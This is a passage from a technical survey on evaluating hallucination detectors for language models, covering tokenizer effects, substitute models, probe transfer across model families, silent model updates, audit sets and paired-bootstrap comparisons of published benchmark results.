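The ratio between the two tokenizers' token counts varies from text to text. If it were constant, a new threshold would solve the problem and the AUROC would not change. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare names, long numbers and words from less common languages. Once a model has written the first piece of a name, the remaining pieces are often easy to predict, which lowers the average uncertainty per token. An invented name can therefore look less suspicious with a tokenizer that splits it into more pieces.

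Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters removes the token count from the formula. If the sentence has 30 characters, both models give $6/30 = 0.20$ per character. This makes whole-sentence scores from different tokenizers easier to compare, but a Chinese character usually carries more information than a Latin letter, so the scores still aren't comparable across languages. Long, predictable words also lower the score without making the guess any more certain. If a model gives the year 1962 a probability of 0.05 and is certain of every other word, "Born in 1962" scores 0.25 per character and "professionally active since 1962" scores 0.09, although the model is equally unsure of the year in both.

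Counting characters also doesn't help with scores based on single tokens. If a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.01, the negative log-probability is 4.61. If the same name is split into two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the maximum and the average are both 2.30. Only the sum is still 4.61, but a sum grows with the length of the name.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is sensitive to tokenization, and compute it with the model and tokenizer that produced the answer. This is sensible for comparing detectors on one generator, but the same perplexity value, such as 3, can still mean different things on two generators.

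### Finding "Yes", "No" and the marked words

A judge model's yes-or-no probability also depends on the tokenizer, because "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space are often three different tokens. Suppose a judge gives "No" a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.15 and "Yes" with a leading space 0.10. A program that looks up only "Yes" and "No" computes $0.30/0.70 = 0.43$ and passes the text at a threshold of 0.5. If it adds up all the variants, as Han and colleagues do, it gets $0.55/0.95 = 0.58$ and flags the text.

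Which token variants of a label matter depends on the model and on how the prompt ends. As Friel and Sanyal describe it, G-Eval uses the probabilities of rating tokens that have a leading space. Another judge model might output the digit without the space, and code that looks up the tokens with the space would then find almost no probability on them. Rescaling the probabilities would hide this problem. Longer labels such as "Hallucinated" and "hallucination-free" may start with the same token, in which case the first token cannot distinguish them.

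People label spans by character, but probes score tokens. In Obeso and colleagues' illustrations, an underline marks each labelled entity and a highlight shows the probe's score for each token. Converting character labels to token labels requires a rule for tokens that cross a span's boundary. If an annotator marks "Berlin" and the token includes the space before it, a rule that accepts only tokens wholly inside the span would leave the word unlabelled. A rule that accepts any overlap would label it correctly, but might also include a neighbouring word or punctuation mark.

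The tokenizer also determines how much each error counts in token-level metrics. Suppose a text has one false name and one false year, and a detector finds only the name. If the name has six tokens and the year has one, the detector's recall is 6/7, or 0.86. If both have two tokens, its recall is 0.50. Scoring each marked item once avoids this weighting but requires a rule for combining the item's token scores. If the rule takes the highest score, as in Obeso and colleagues' probes, an item with more tokens has more chances of a high score. If it takes the average, easily predicted final tokens can hide an uncertain first one.

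### When another model supplies the probabilities

When a generator's token probabilities are unavailable, researchers run the text through another model and use that model's probabilities instead. A low probability then means that the substitute would have been unlikely to write the same words, whereas one from the generator would suggest that it had several plausible continuations. The substitute's score may catch a confident error if the substitute would have answered correctly, or miss a low-confidence guess that matches an error the substitute tends to make.

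In ChainPoll (2023), Friel and Sanyal computed their probability-based baseline with an older OpenAI model, text-curie-001, because OpenAI's API gave no token probabilities for GPT-3.5, which wrote most of the answers in that comparison. They observed similar performance with two larger models, text-davinci-003 and davinci-002, and concluded that the choice of substitute made little difference.

That conclusion has weak support, because the baseline's average AUROC was only 0.550. Several models can perform alike on a score with so little signal because none of them works. The comparison also leaves out the most relevant alternative, GPT-3.5's own probabilities.

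A substitute model can also do well for the wrong reason. Perplexity's strong result on SummEval, for example, probably came from incoherent summaries. Friel and Sanyal say that this advantage disappears when a strong model both writes the texts and supplies the probabilities, but their main results don't test that, because text-curie-001 still supplied the probabilities for GPT-3.5's answers. They also found Wikipedia pages copied word for word among the correct texts in the SelfCheckGPT data. A substitute that has memorised those pages will give them very high probabilities because the text is familiar, and this will look like an ability to tell true text from false.

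*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of substitutes. It labels 18,785 short units, such as names, dates and phrases, in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. About 15% of the units were hallucinated. Yeh and colleagues computed five uncertainty scores with 17 open models, none of which had written the biographies, and averaged the token scores within each unit. The table gives their results with Llama 3 8B. The best F1 uses the threshold that maximizes F1 on the test data.

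| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| SAR, token version | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Claim-conditioned probability compares a token with alternatives that would change the meaning. It reaches its best F1 at a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.15, the same result as flagging everything. The token version of SAR gives more weight to words whose removal changes the sentence's meaning. The Focus method scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare they are, and passes uncertainty on from earlier tokens to later ones that attend to them.

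The choice of model affected the results much less than the choice of score. Focus was the best score with every model family. In the six families with two sizes, the larger model usually improved the results by less than 0.01. The exception was Focus with Gemma 2, where AUROC rose by 0.12 from the 9B to the 27B version. With Llama 3 8B, by comparison, the gap between likelihood and Focus was 0.21.

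One reason may be that part of Focus's advantage comes from a keyword filter rather than a language model. A separate program picks out the keywords, and every other word gets a score of zero. The labels treat neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, so the filter gets many easy cases right whichever model supplies the probabilities. Likelihood lacks this filter, and it also matches the location of errors poorly. The models tend to be least confident at the start of a sentence, but hallucinations make up 9% of the first six words and 36% of the last six.

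A better model doesn't necessarily remove false alarms either. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a correct list of an actor's films. The list could begin with any of several titles, so each gets a fairly low probability even if the model knows all of them. This would affect the generator's own probabilities too, but the experiment didn't test those, so it supports a conclusion only about substitutes on one type of text from one generator.

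### Why a probe fails on another model

Likelihood and entropy have no trained parameters, so researchers can compute them afresh for each model, whereas a probe keeps the weights it learned from one model's hidden states. In the earlier results, SAPLMA fell to near chance on unfamiliar model families. A pilot experiment by Deng and colleagues makes it unlikely that this was caused by padding the hidden states to the same length. They used three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, whose hidden states already had equal lengths. Three kinds of probe scored well on the model that supplied their training data but close to chance on the other two.

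For example, suppose one model represents doubt in the first of two numbers and the topic in the second, while another model does the reverse. A probe trained on the first model to measure doubt from the first number would measure the topic when applied to the other model.

Distances between hidden states avoid this particular problem. The points (3, 1) and (0, 1) are 3 apart, and they are still 3 apart if both pairs of numbers swap places. CHORD, Deng and colleagues' detector, builds on such relations. For tokens at positions $t$ and $t'$ with hidden states $h_t$ and $h_{t'}$, a simple version of the relation is

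$$R(t,t') = e^{-|t-t'|/\tau}\,\lVert h_t - h_{t'}\rVert,$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance in the text. For each token, the method averages the hidden states of the other tokens, using these relations as weights, and then averages the results over all tokens. Other versions relate layers of the model or blocks of numbers within a hidden state, and a joint version combines all of these.

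Deng and colleagues trained a small classifier on features from one model and tested it on features from another, for five pairs of models. They also measured how similarly two models arrange the same examples by finding each example's ten nearest neighbours in both models and calculating the share in common. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.002.

| Features | Overlap of neighbours | AUROC on the other model |
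|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 0.03–0.11 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.10–0.24 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.17–0.30 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks | 0.07–0.21 | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three combined | 0.15–0.30 | 0.69–0.73 |

Similar neighbourhoods do not guarantee that a detector will transfer. Relations between layers overlap more than relations between blocks but have a lower AUROC. Token relations perform about as well as perplexity, which scores about 0.63 on the same data and needs no labels.

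The formula doesn't explain why these features transfer so much better than a plain average of hidden states. The relations don't depend on the order of the numbers in a hidden state, but the final features are still weighted averages of hidden states, in each model's own coordinates. With two tokens, each has only one neighbour, so the relation has no effect and the result is the average of the two hidden states. With more tokens, the relations change only how much each hidden state contributes. An independent rerun would be valuable.

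The full CHORD detector learns its relations and is trained to transfer between models. It averages 0.804 over eight generators and seven benchmarks, compared with 0.708 without the learned relations and 0.727 without the transfer training. Both lower scores are close to the 0.715 of InterrogateLLM, an untrained method that asks a model to reconstruct the question from the answer and compares the result with the original. Labelling data for CHORD is therefore worthwhile only when both parts are used.

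In another test, Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed and withheld one benchmark from training. The older learned detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68, well above their near-chance results on new model families. This supports the view that unfamiliar hidden states cause most of the failure, although the training data also differed between the two tests. None of the experiments covers a small update to a single model, which might preserve more of the old coordinates.

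The effect of changing models depends on whether the detector carries learned weights from one model to another. These results are therefore compatible with HalluEntity, in which the choice of model mattered little. The table shows the lowest and highest average AUROC of several methods over CHORD's eight generators.

| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, trained on other model families | 0.51 | 0.52 |
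| Stated confidence | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| CHORD, trained on other model families | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The scores of the four training-free methods vary by about 0.03 between generators, which is less than the gaps between most of the methods. For such methods, CHORD's data are consistent with HalluEntity. But an ordinary probe loses nearly all of its usefulness when the model changes.

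### Four roles that a model can have

A statement such as "we updated the model" is ambiguous, because a comparison can use language models in several roles.

| Role | What a new version can change |
|---|---|
| Generator, which writes the texts | how many errors there are, what kind they are, and the internal signals |
| Detector's own model, which gives verdicts, extracts claims or supplies probabilities | the scores for the same texts |
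| Labelling judge, which decides what counts as hallucinated | the labels for the same texts |
| Hosted interface, through which users reach a provider's model | default settings, access to token probabilities, or the model itself |

One model can have several roles in the same comparison. In the ChainPoll comparison, GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers and also gave ChainPoll's verdicts, while GPT-4 labelled two of the four datasets. Replacing GPT-3.5 throughout would change both the errors to be detected and the detector, so a reader could not tell which change had affected the scores.

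Changing the model a detector is built on can reverse a ranking even if the texts and labels stay the same. *Enoki* (2026) includes HalluEntity results for detectors fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The Llama detector leads by 0.720 to 0.689 when both are trained on RAGTruth, but the Qwen detector leads by 0.708 to 0.673 when both are trained on PsiloQA. Which of these two models makes the better detector therefore depends on the training set.

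### How a new generator changes the errors

In Friel and Sanyal's study, GPT-4 judged that 20% of the summaries in SummEval contained a hallucination, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's summaries of the same documents. For the earlier example of a detector that flags 80% of hallucinated texts and 20% of correct ones, that drop in prevalence would cut precision from 0.50 to 0.11 and F1 from 0.62 to 0.19.

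AUROC would not drop for that reason, but the estimate would become less certain. A test set of 1,000 summaries would contain 200 hallucinated texts at the old rate and 30 at the new one. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.75, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.04 in the first case and ±0.10 in the second. Many published detectors differ by less than that.

The remaining errors may also differ in kind. A weak generator can produce sentences that hardly make sense, whereas a stronger one is more likely to write a fluent sentence with one wrong date. A detector that relies on unusual wording would then lose much of its signal, but one that looks up dates might still catch the error.

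Researchers often respond to low error rates by choosing harder questions, which changes the test. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that ChatGPT made too few errors on common questions to fill a benchmark. The researchers therefore looked for subjects that ChatGPT might not know, using the number of Google results to estimate roughly how often each one appeared in the training data, and asked it for a short encyclopedia article on each. A later model may know these subjects better, in which case the same questions would produce a smaller share of errors. New questions would restore the share, but the two models would then have been tested on different questions.

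### Replaying old texts and crossing the versions

Suppose a researcher has saved 1,000 labeled answers from last year's generator. Running a new detector on them keeps the texts fixed, so any difference from the old detector's results must come from the detector. But this test doesn't measure how well either detector finds the current generator's errors. Measuring that requires new answers, which need new labels and will have a different prevalence of hallucinations.

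Replaying old answers is harder for detectors that use internal signals. If the researcher feeds those answers into the new generator, its probabilities and hidden states describe text from the old model, so the new generator acts as a substitute for the old one. SelfCheckGPT has the same problem if its samples come from the new generator. A proper replay requires the old model, or saved copies of its samples and signals.

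In an invented example of mixing model versions, one paper reports an AUROC of 0.80 for detector A on an old generator, and a later paper reports 0.85 for detector B on a new one. B appears to lead by 0.05, but the generator changed as well as the detector. A crossed test would separate the two effects by running both detectors on both generators.

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
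| Detector A | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Detector B | 0.78 | 0.85 |

A leads on both. The new generator's errors are easier to detect, which adds 0.06 to A's score and 0.07 to B's. The published difference splits into an effect of the detector and an effect of the generator:

$$0.85 - 0.80 = \underbrace{(0.85 - 0.86)}_{\text{detector: } -0.01} + \underbrace{(0.86 - 0.80)}_{\text{generator: } +0.06}.$$

Readers can't calculate this split from the two published numbers because it also requires A's result on the new generator. Leads of 0.01 and 0.02 could also be due to chance in a test of ordinary size. The safer conclusion is that B's apparent advantage has disappeared and that A may be slightly better.

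Deng and colleagues' results include a real example of this. InterrogateLLM has a higher average than semantic entropy on all eight generators. But semantic entropy scores 0.721 on Llama 3.3 70B, and InterrogateLLM scores 0.707 on Llama 3.2 3B. If two separate papers had each reported only one of these scores, semantic entropy would have looked better.

### When the labelling judge changes

A crossed test also needs the same labelling procedure for both generators. Suppose an old judge labels 300 of 1,000 answers as hallucinated, and two detectors both rank these 300 above all the others, so each has an AUROC of 1. A newer, stricter judge labels 100 more answers as hallucinated. Detector A had given those 100 its lowest scores, while detector B had ranked them just below the original 300. With the new labels, B still has an AUROC of 1 but A falls to 0.75, even though the texts and the detectors'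 scores haven't changed.

The new judge may well be right, in which case B is better at finding the subtler errors. But we would then have learned as much about the labels as about the detectors, and only a human check could confirm the result.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports that wording, context and the choice of model moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points when language models labelled business texts. The experiments did not involve hallucination labels, and they compared different prompts and models rather than one model over time. They still show how large the effect could be if a provider replaced the model behind a labelling service.

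Camuffo and colleagues recommend treating a labelling model as an instrument whose readings vary, and repeating the labels with several prompts, samples and models. Repetition shows how stable a label is, but a stable label can still be wrong. They also stress that high average accuracy is not enough if the remaining errors correlate with a variable under study, which for detectors could be the generator's version. If the labelling model misses a newer generator's fluent mistakes more often than an older one's clumsy mistakes, the newer generator will seem to hallucinate less than it does.

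### Silent updates and retired models

A researcher may end up testing a different model without choosing to. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider can update the model behind an interface without telling its users. The replacement might be a newer version, a smaller model or one with lower numerical precision. The paper cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 releases several months apart, in which performance improved on some tasks and got worse on others. A detector prompt may also stop working well after an update, since developers often tune prompts to one model.

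Dima and colleagues propose detecting such changes from the text itself. They collect many responses to the same prompts before and after a suspected change, such as 2,000 invented reviews from each model, and measure features of the wording, including emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and estimates how likely a gap that large would be if nothing had changed.

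Testing many features produces more false alarms, just as checking many claims does, so each test needs a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features, each would be tested at the 0.25% level instead of 5%.

The method could distinguish several known models, including five from OpenAI. This is good evidence that it can detect when a provider swaps one model for another, but weaker evidence that it would detect a small update. A detector's style could also change without any loss of accuracy, or stay the same while its verdicts change, so anyone who relies on a hosted detector needs to test the verdicts directly.

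Retired models cause a more permanent problem. Dima and colleagues note that four of OpenAI's older completion models were no longer available in January 2024. One of them, text-curie-001, had supplied the probabilities for the ChainPoll comparison dated October 2023, so within about three months other researchers could no longer rerun that baseline with the same model.

A pinned version, a dated release that the provider promises not to change, protects against silent updates but not against retirement. It also doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Dima and colleagues cite a study in which 60% to 70% of coding tasks had no identical test outputs across repeated requests. Setting the sampling temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Researchers can keep their own copy of an open model, but they need to save the tokenizer, prompt format and numerical precision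 along with the weights, since each can change a detector's scores.

### Fixed audit sets

An audit set is a fixed collection of texts with saved labels that someone runs through a detector at regular intervals. Because the texts and labels don't change, a shift in the results must come from the detector, its interface or random variation. Running the set twice on the same day gives a rough estimate of the random variation.

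A fixed set of texts can reveal fairly small changes in a detector's accuracy because each new verdict can be compared with the earlier one on the same text. Suppose a detector judges 400 of 500 texts correctly in January. By June, 28 verdicts have changed from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so it judges 384 correctly and its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 76.8%. If the detector had become neither better nor worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. With two different samples of 500 texts, the same 3.2-point drop would be well within the sampling error of about 5 points.

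The labels should come from people or from saved verdicts. If a hosted judge relabels the set each time, an update to the judge can look like a change in the detector. For detectors based on internal signals, the set should also include the generator's original probabilities, samples or hidden states, so that later runs are still possible if the generator is retired.

An audit set can become outdated. A detector could perform as well as it did in 2023 on a set of mistakes from a 2023 generator, yet miss most of the mistakes a current model makes. A second set of newly generated and labelled texts can test for this. If the first set is published in full, later models may be trained on it, and a detector built on one of them could then recognise the texts instead of checking them.

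## How to design and read a comparison across settings

A researcher who tests detectors on a new task cannot remove every confound, but a careful design makes most of them visible in the results. The main extra work is running each detector in more than one setting. With scores from only one setting, the researcher cannot tell whether a detector did poorly because the method is weak or because it was adapted badly.

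### Setting up the test

The first step is to run every baseline on its native task, with the original prompt, data and language model where these still exist. If the published AUROC is 0.80 and the rerun gives 0.79, the code is probably sound, so a low score on the new task probably comes from the task or the adaptation. If the rerun gives 0.65, the researcher should look for a bug or a missing detail before going further.

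OpenHalDet lists each detector's original models and datasets but doesn't rerun the detectors in those settings, which makes its low scores for semantic entropy hard to interpret. The method's original datasets include TriviaQA, SQuAD and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, its AUROCs in OpenHalDet are 0.709 on TriviaQA, 0.615 on a later version of SQuAD and 0.503 on SVAMP, all well below Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790. Several changes could explain the drop, including a different entailment model, which Li and colleagues used because the one in some earlier implementations did not run on their system. They also asked for step-by-step solutions to the arithmetic problems. Two solutions with the same answer but different working may not entail each other, so the method could count them as different meanings. A rerun in the original setting would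 show whether OpenHalDet's code can reach 0.790.

The results should show each baseline's native and adapted scores side by side. A claim checker that falls from 0.81 on biographies to 0.69 on explanations is a good detector on an unfamiliar task, whereas one that scores 0.69 on both may be mediocre. The new detector should also be tested on the baselines' native tasks, because otherwise only the baselines are tested on unfamiliar material.

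All methods should also get the same labelled development texts, a similar number of prompt attempts and a similar limit on model calls. Some detectors can't use labels, so it helps to report results for several amounts of labelled data. A timing test by Li and colleagues hints at how much the amount can matter. In their full test on four datasets with Llama 3.2 3B, Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA, averaged 0.725, against 0.705 for SAR, a sampling method that needs no labels. In the timing test, which used at most 100 responses per dataset, SAPLMA averaged 0.583 and SAR 0.848. SAPLMA had only about 60 labelled responses per dataset to train on. The test sets had about 20 responses each, so the size of the gap means little, but a probe could well lose with so few labels. It also helps to report running time, which varied widely in the timing test. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds for 100 responses,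 while most methods that draw five extra samples took more than 430.

A researcher can vary the detector's prompt as well as the generator, and run every combination. Suppose a new detector's AUROC ranges from 0.70 to 0.78 over three reasonable prompts, and a baseline's from 0.71 to 0.76. Comparing the best prompts gives the new detector a lead of 0.02, but most other pairings would give a different result. Five detectors, four generators and three prompts per detector make 60 runs. This is less work than it seems, because labelling usually takes the most effort and every detector can score the same four sets of labelled responses.

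The researcher should then publish each item's label and scores, with the exact versions of the models, prompts and code. This lets others test whether one detector's lead over another is larger than chance would produce.

### The paired bootstrap

A gap of 0.05 between two detectors on one test set would have been different with another sample of texts. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary by drawing new test sets from the existing one. "Paired" means that both detectors are compared on the same texts in each draw.

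Take three faulty explanations (F1 to F3) and three sound ones (S1 to S3).

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The new detector ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly and the baseline seven, so their AUROCs are 0.89 and 0.78. You can make a new test set by drawing three faulty explanations at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and then drawing three sound ones the same way. Some texts may appear more than once and others not at all. You then compute both AUROCs on the new set and subtract.

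| | Faulty | Sound | New detector | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | F1, F2, F3 | S1, S2, S3 | 0.89 | 0.78 | +0.11 |
| Draw 1 | F1, F2, F2 | S1, S3, S3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | +0.22 |
| Draw 2 | F1, F3, F3 | S1, S1, S2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 |

In a real analysis, one repeats the draw several thousand times, sorts the differences, and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% to get a 95% interval. With only six texts, one can compute the difference for all 729 equally likely draws. The interval runs from −0.44 to +0.67, and the new detector is behind in 22% of the draws, so its lead of 0.11 is very weak evidence that it is better.

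Pairing matters because both detectors tend to do badly on the same hard texts. If their AUROCs have standard errors $s_A$ and $s_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across draws, the standard error of the difference is

$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho s_A s_B}.$$

With $s_A = s_B = 0.03$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the standard error of the difference is 0.019, and a lead of 0.05 has an interval of about 0.01 to 0.09. Treating the detectors as if they had scored separate samples ($\rho = 0$) would give a standard error of 0.042 and an interval of about −0.03 to 0.13.

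Comparing separate intervals for each detector can mislead. On 1,964 TriviaQA responses, Li and colleagues report 0.860 for a probe called MIND (interval 0.846 to 0.876) and 0.845 for the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT (0.829 to 0.863). Although these intervals overlap, a paired analysis could still show a statistically clear difference. Li and colleagues caution that their intervals are not pairwise tests.

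If several explanations answer the same question, they are not independent, so the researcher should draw whole questions rather than individual explanations. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. Wrong labels, another training run or a different prompt could still change the result. With many baselines and datasets, some intervals will exclude zero by chance, so it is better to name the main comparison in advance.

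### Sixteen methods in one pipeline

OpenHalDet removes many of the differences that arise when detectors are tested in separate papers. Li and colleagues convert 17 datasets to one format. Eight cover various kinds of question answering, and the other nine cover answers from retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. Each of four generators answers each question once and then generates five more samples. GPT-4o-mini labels the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The program stores the texts, token probabilities and hidden states, so all 16 methods use the same data.

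The table shows the method with the highest AUROC for each task and generator. MIND, SAPLMA, PRISM and SEP are probes that Li and colleagues train on labelled responses.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM 0.82 | MIND 0.78 | SAPLMA 0.81 | MIND 0.78 |
| Retrieved documents | PRISM 0.80 | SAPLMA 0.70 | MIND 0.79 | MIND 0.84 |
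| Summaries | PRISM 0.68 | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) 0.70 | MIND 0.67 | PRISM 0.67 |
| Mathematics | MIND 0.84 | MIND 0.79 | Self-evaluation 0.77 | Length-normalised entropy 0.83 |
| Science | PRISM 0.81 | MIND 0.81 | MIND 0.79 | MIND 0.81 |
| Code | EigenScore 0.72 | Self-evaluation 0.77 | Self-evaluation 0.65 | SEP 0.69 |
| Tool use | SAPLMA 0.93 | MIND 0.88 | SAPLMA 0.90 | SAPLMA 0.88 |
| Multilingual reading | SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) 0.74 | SAR 0.80 | MIND 0.72 | MIND 0.75 |

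Ten methods rank first at least once, counting the two versions of SelfCheckGPT separately. With Llama 3.2 3B, self-evaluation ranks first of 17 methods on code and 16th on multilingual reading. Averaged over all datasets, SEP ranks third with Llama 3.1 8B and 12th with Llama 3.2 3B.

Still, the four trained probes lead in 24 of the 32 cells. Li and colleagues conclude that more access to a model does not guarantee better detection. They point out that on Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use internal signals average 0.659, slightly less than the 0.665 average for methods that use token probabilities. But the 0.659 average combines MIND at 0.755 with CCS at 0.567, so it is a poor guide to what a user could achieve by choosing a good method.

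The probes' lead also depends on labels. They learned from labelled responses to the same datasets that supplied the test items, while the sampling methods used no labels. Two of the probes did not originally need hallucination labels, because MIND generated its own training labels and SEP learned to predict semantic entropy. Li and colleagues trained both directly on hallucination labels so that they would work on every task. This is reasonable for a broad benchmark, but the results apply to the retrained versions.

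Li and colleagues use the test set to decide whether a high score from a detector should count as a sign of hallucination or of correctness, and none of their published AUROCs is below 0.5. This inflates the AUROCs of weak detectors on small test sets. For Llama 3.2 3B, the test set of one programming dataset has 33 responses. A detector with random scores would average about 0.59 there, because any AUROC below 0.5 is replaced by one equally far above it.

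### Criteria for the test data

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* proposes seven criteria for a benchmark. The errors in the responses should arise naturally, people should check the test labels, and the source texts should be long. The training labels should contain realistic mistakes, since users rarely have perfect labels. The data should include both contradictions and unsupported additions, and should cover several generators and several subject areas. None of the 23 earlier benchmarks in the paper meets all seven criteria. The paper's own dataset, TRIVIA+, is designed to meet them all. It has 3,224 responses from three generators and source texts of up to 94,000 characters. The researchers could not name one of the generators, a commercial model, for legal reasons, so nobody else can collect new answers from it.

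The table gives F1 for three of the detectors on four datasets. The judge and SelfCheckGPT use the same Claude model, and the fine-tuned detector is a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Judge model | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | not tested | 0.663 |

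Each detector ranks first in at least one setting. The near-perfect 0.996 is on HaluEval, where a model was asked to write the false answers, and it supports the criterion that errors should arise naturally. On TRIVIA+, the ranking also depends on the metric. SelfCheckGPT has the highest AUROC (0.795), ahead of the fine-tuned detector (0.777) and the judge (0.766). The F1 comparison is also uneven, because the researchers chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector on the test data, while the judge returned verdicts rather than scores.

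The judge again has the highest published area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.742, against 0.632 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.617 for SelfCheckGPT. That lead appears to come from how the software drew the curve. A judge that gives only verdicts has one point on the curve, here at a recall of 0.821 and a precision of 0.601. Joining that point by straight lines to a precision of 1 at zero recall and to the prevalence at full recall gives an area of exactly 0.742. The average-precision formula, which doesn't credit the judge with points it cannot reach, gives about 0.56 and puts it last of the three. Readers can work this out only because the paper also reports precision, recall and accuracy.

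The paper also measures how much machine-made labels favour detectors similar to the model that made them. The researchers scored the detectors against human labels and then against labels from an LLM judge. One detector was a version of the judge with three worked examples in its prompt, and its F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.929 with the judge's labels. SelfCheckGPT rose from 0.675 to 0.763 and the fine-tuned detector from 0.663 to 0.708. The judge-based detector's lead over SelfCheckGPT therefore grew from 0.017 to 0.166 without any change to the detectors. OpenHalDet's labels also come from a judge model, but that model is given reference answers, which should reduce this bias.

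All seven criteria concern the data, so a comparison on a benchmark that meets them all could still be unfair if someone adapts the baselines badly.

### Why different detectors suit different failures

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, offer an explanation for the changes in rank. They distinguish errors in which the model lacks the knowledge, has learned something false, is distracted by a detail in the prompt, or reasons unstably. As an example of distraction, they ask a model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him.

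The detector removes the most influential keyword from the prompt and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. Removing the keyword often shifts the preference to the right answer if the original response was wrong, but more often leaves no clear preference if it was correct. The method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists when the model appeared to have learned the relevant facts.

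Tong and colleagues expect this signal to work best for distraction, uncertainty scores for unstable reasoning, and external evidence for cases where the model's knowledge is unreliable. Benchmarks contain these errors in different proportions, and no family of detectors led on every benchmark. Researchers can test this account by checking whether a detector's lead grows as the type of error it detects best becomes more common. The new method compares two candidate answers, so it would need changes before it could check an open-ended explanation.

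### Three strengths of claim

A results table can support claims of very different strength, the most modest being that this implementation performed best on this data. That claim requires prompts and thresholds chosen on separate data, trustworthy labels, and a paired interval for the performance difference that excludes zero.

If an approach suits a particular kind of failure, its lead over other approaches should be concentrated on that failure and recur with other generators and datasets. The researcher also has to show that the approach is responsible for the lead, for example by changing only the unit of checking and keeping the language model the same.

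To claim that a detector is better in general, its developers would need to show that it beats the baselines across many tasks, generators and types of error, including on the tasks the baselines were designed for. Independent results would greatly strengthen the claim.

The invented table below compares a new detector that judges whole explanations with two older claim checkers that have new prompts for the task. Half of the faulty science explanations contain a false fact, and the other half contain only a faulty link between true facts. Each half is compared with the same sound explanations.

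| AUROC | New detector | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, published result | none | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Biographies, rerun | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Science explanations, all | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Science explanations, false facts | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Science explanations, faulty links | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Science explanations, second generator | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
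| Medical explanations | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A paper might report only the third row and conclude that the new detector outperforms claim checkers. If the paired interval for its lead over checker A in that row runs from 0.04 to 0.14, the modest claim holds for checker A. For checker B, the row shows only that the new detector beat this copy of B. The copy is probably faulty, since it scored 0.68 on B's native task, where the published score is 0.80.

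There is some support for the claim that checking whole explanations works better for detecting faulty links. The new detector leads checker A by 0.22 on faulty links and trails it by 0.04 on false facts, as one would expect if splitting the text loses the links. But the new detector may also use a stronger language model. A fair test would give checker A the same model and instruct its splitter to write out each link as a claim. If that closed the gap, better splitting would be enough to detect the faulty links. The researcher should also report results on faulty links for the second generator and the medical explanations, since the table has only overall scores for them.

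In the table, checker A is far ahead on biographies, which contradicts the general claim. It is also slightly ahead on medical explanations, though a gap of 0.03 could be chance. Checker A also indicates which claim is false, which AUROC does not measure. Belikova and Rykov recommend separate metrics for detecting an error, locating it and naming its type, because a single score can mix these abilities. A user who cares about both kinds of fault might reasonably run both detectors.

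### The value of results tied to a setting

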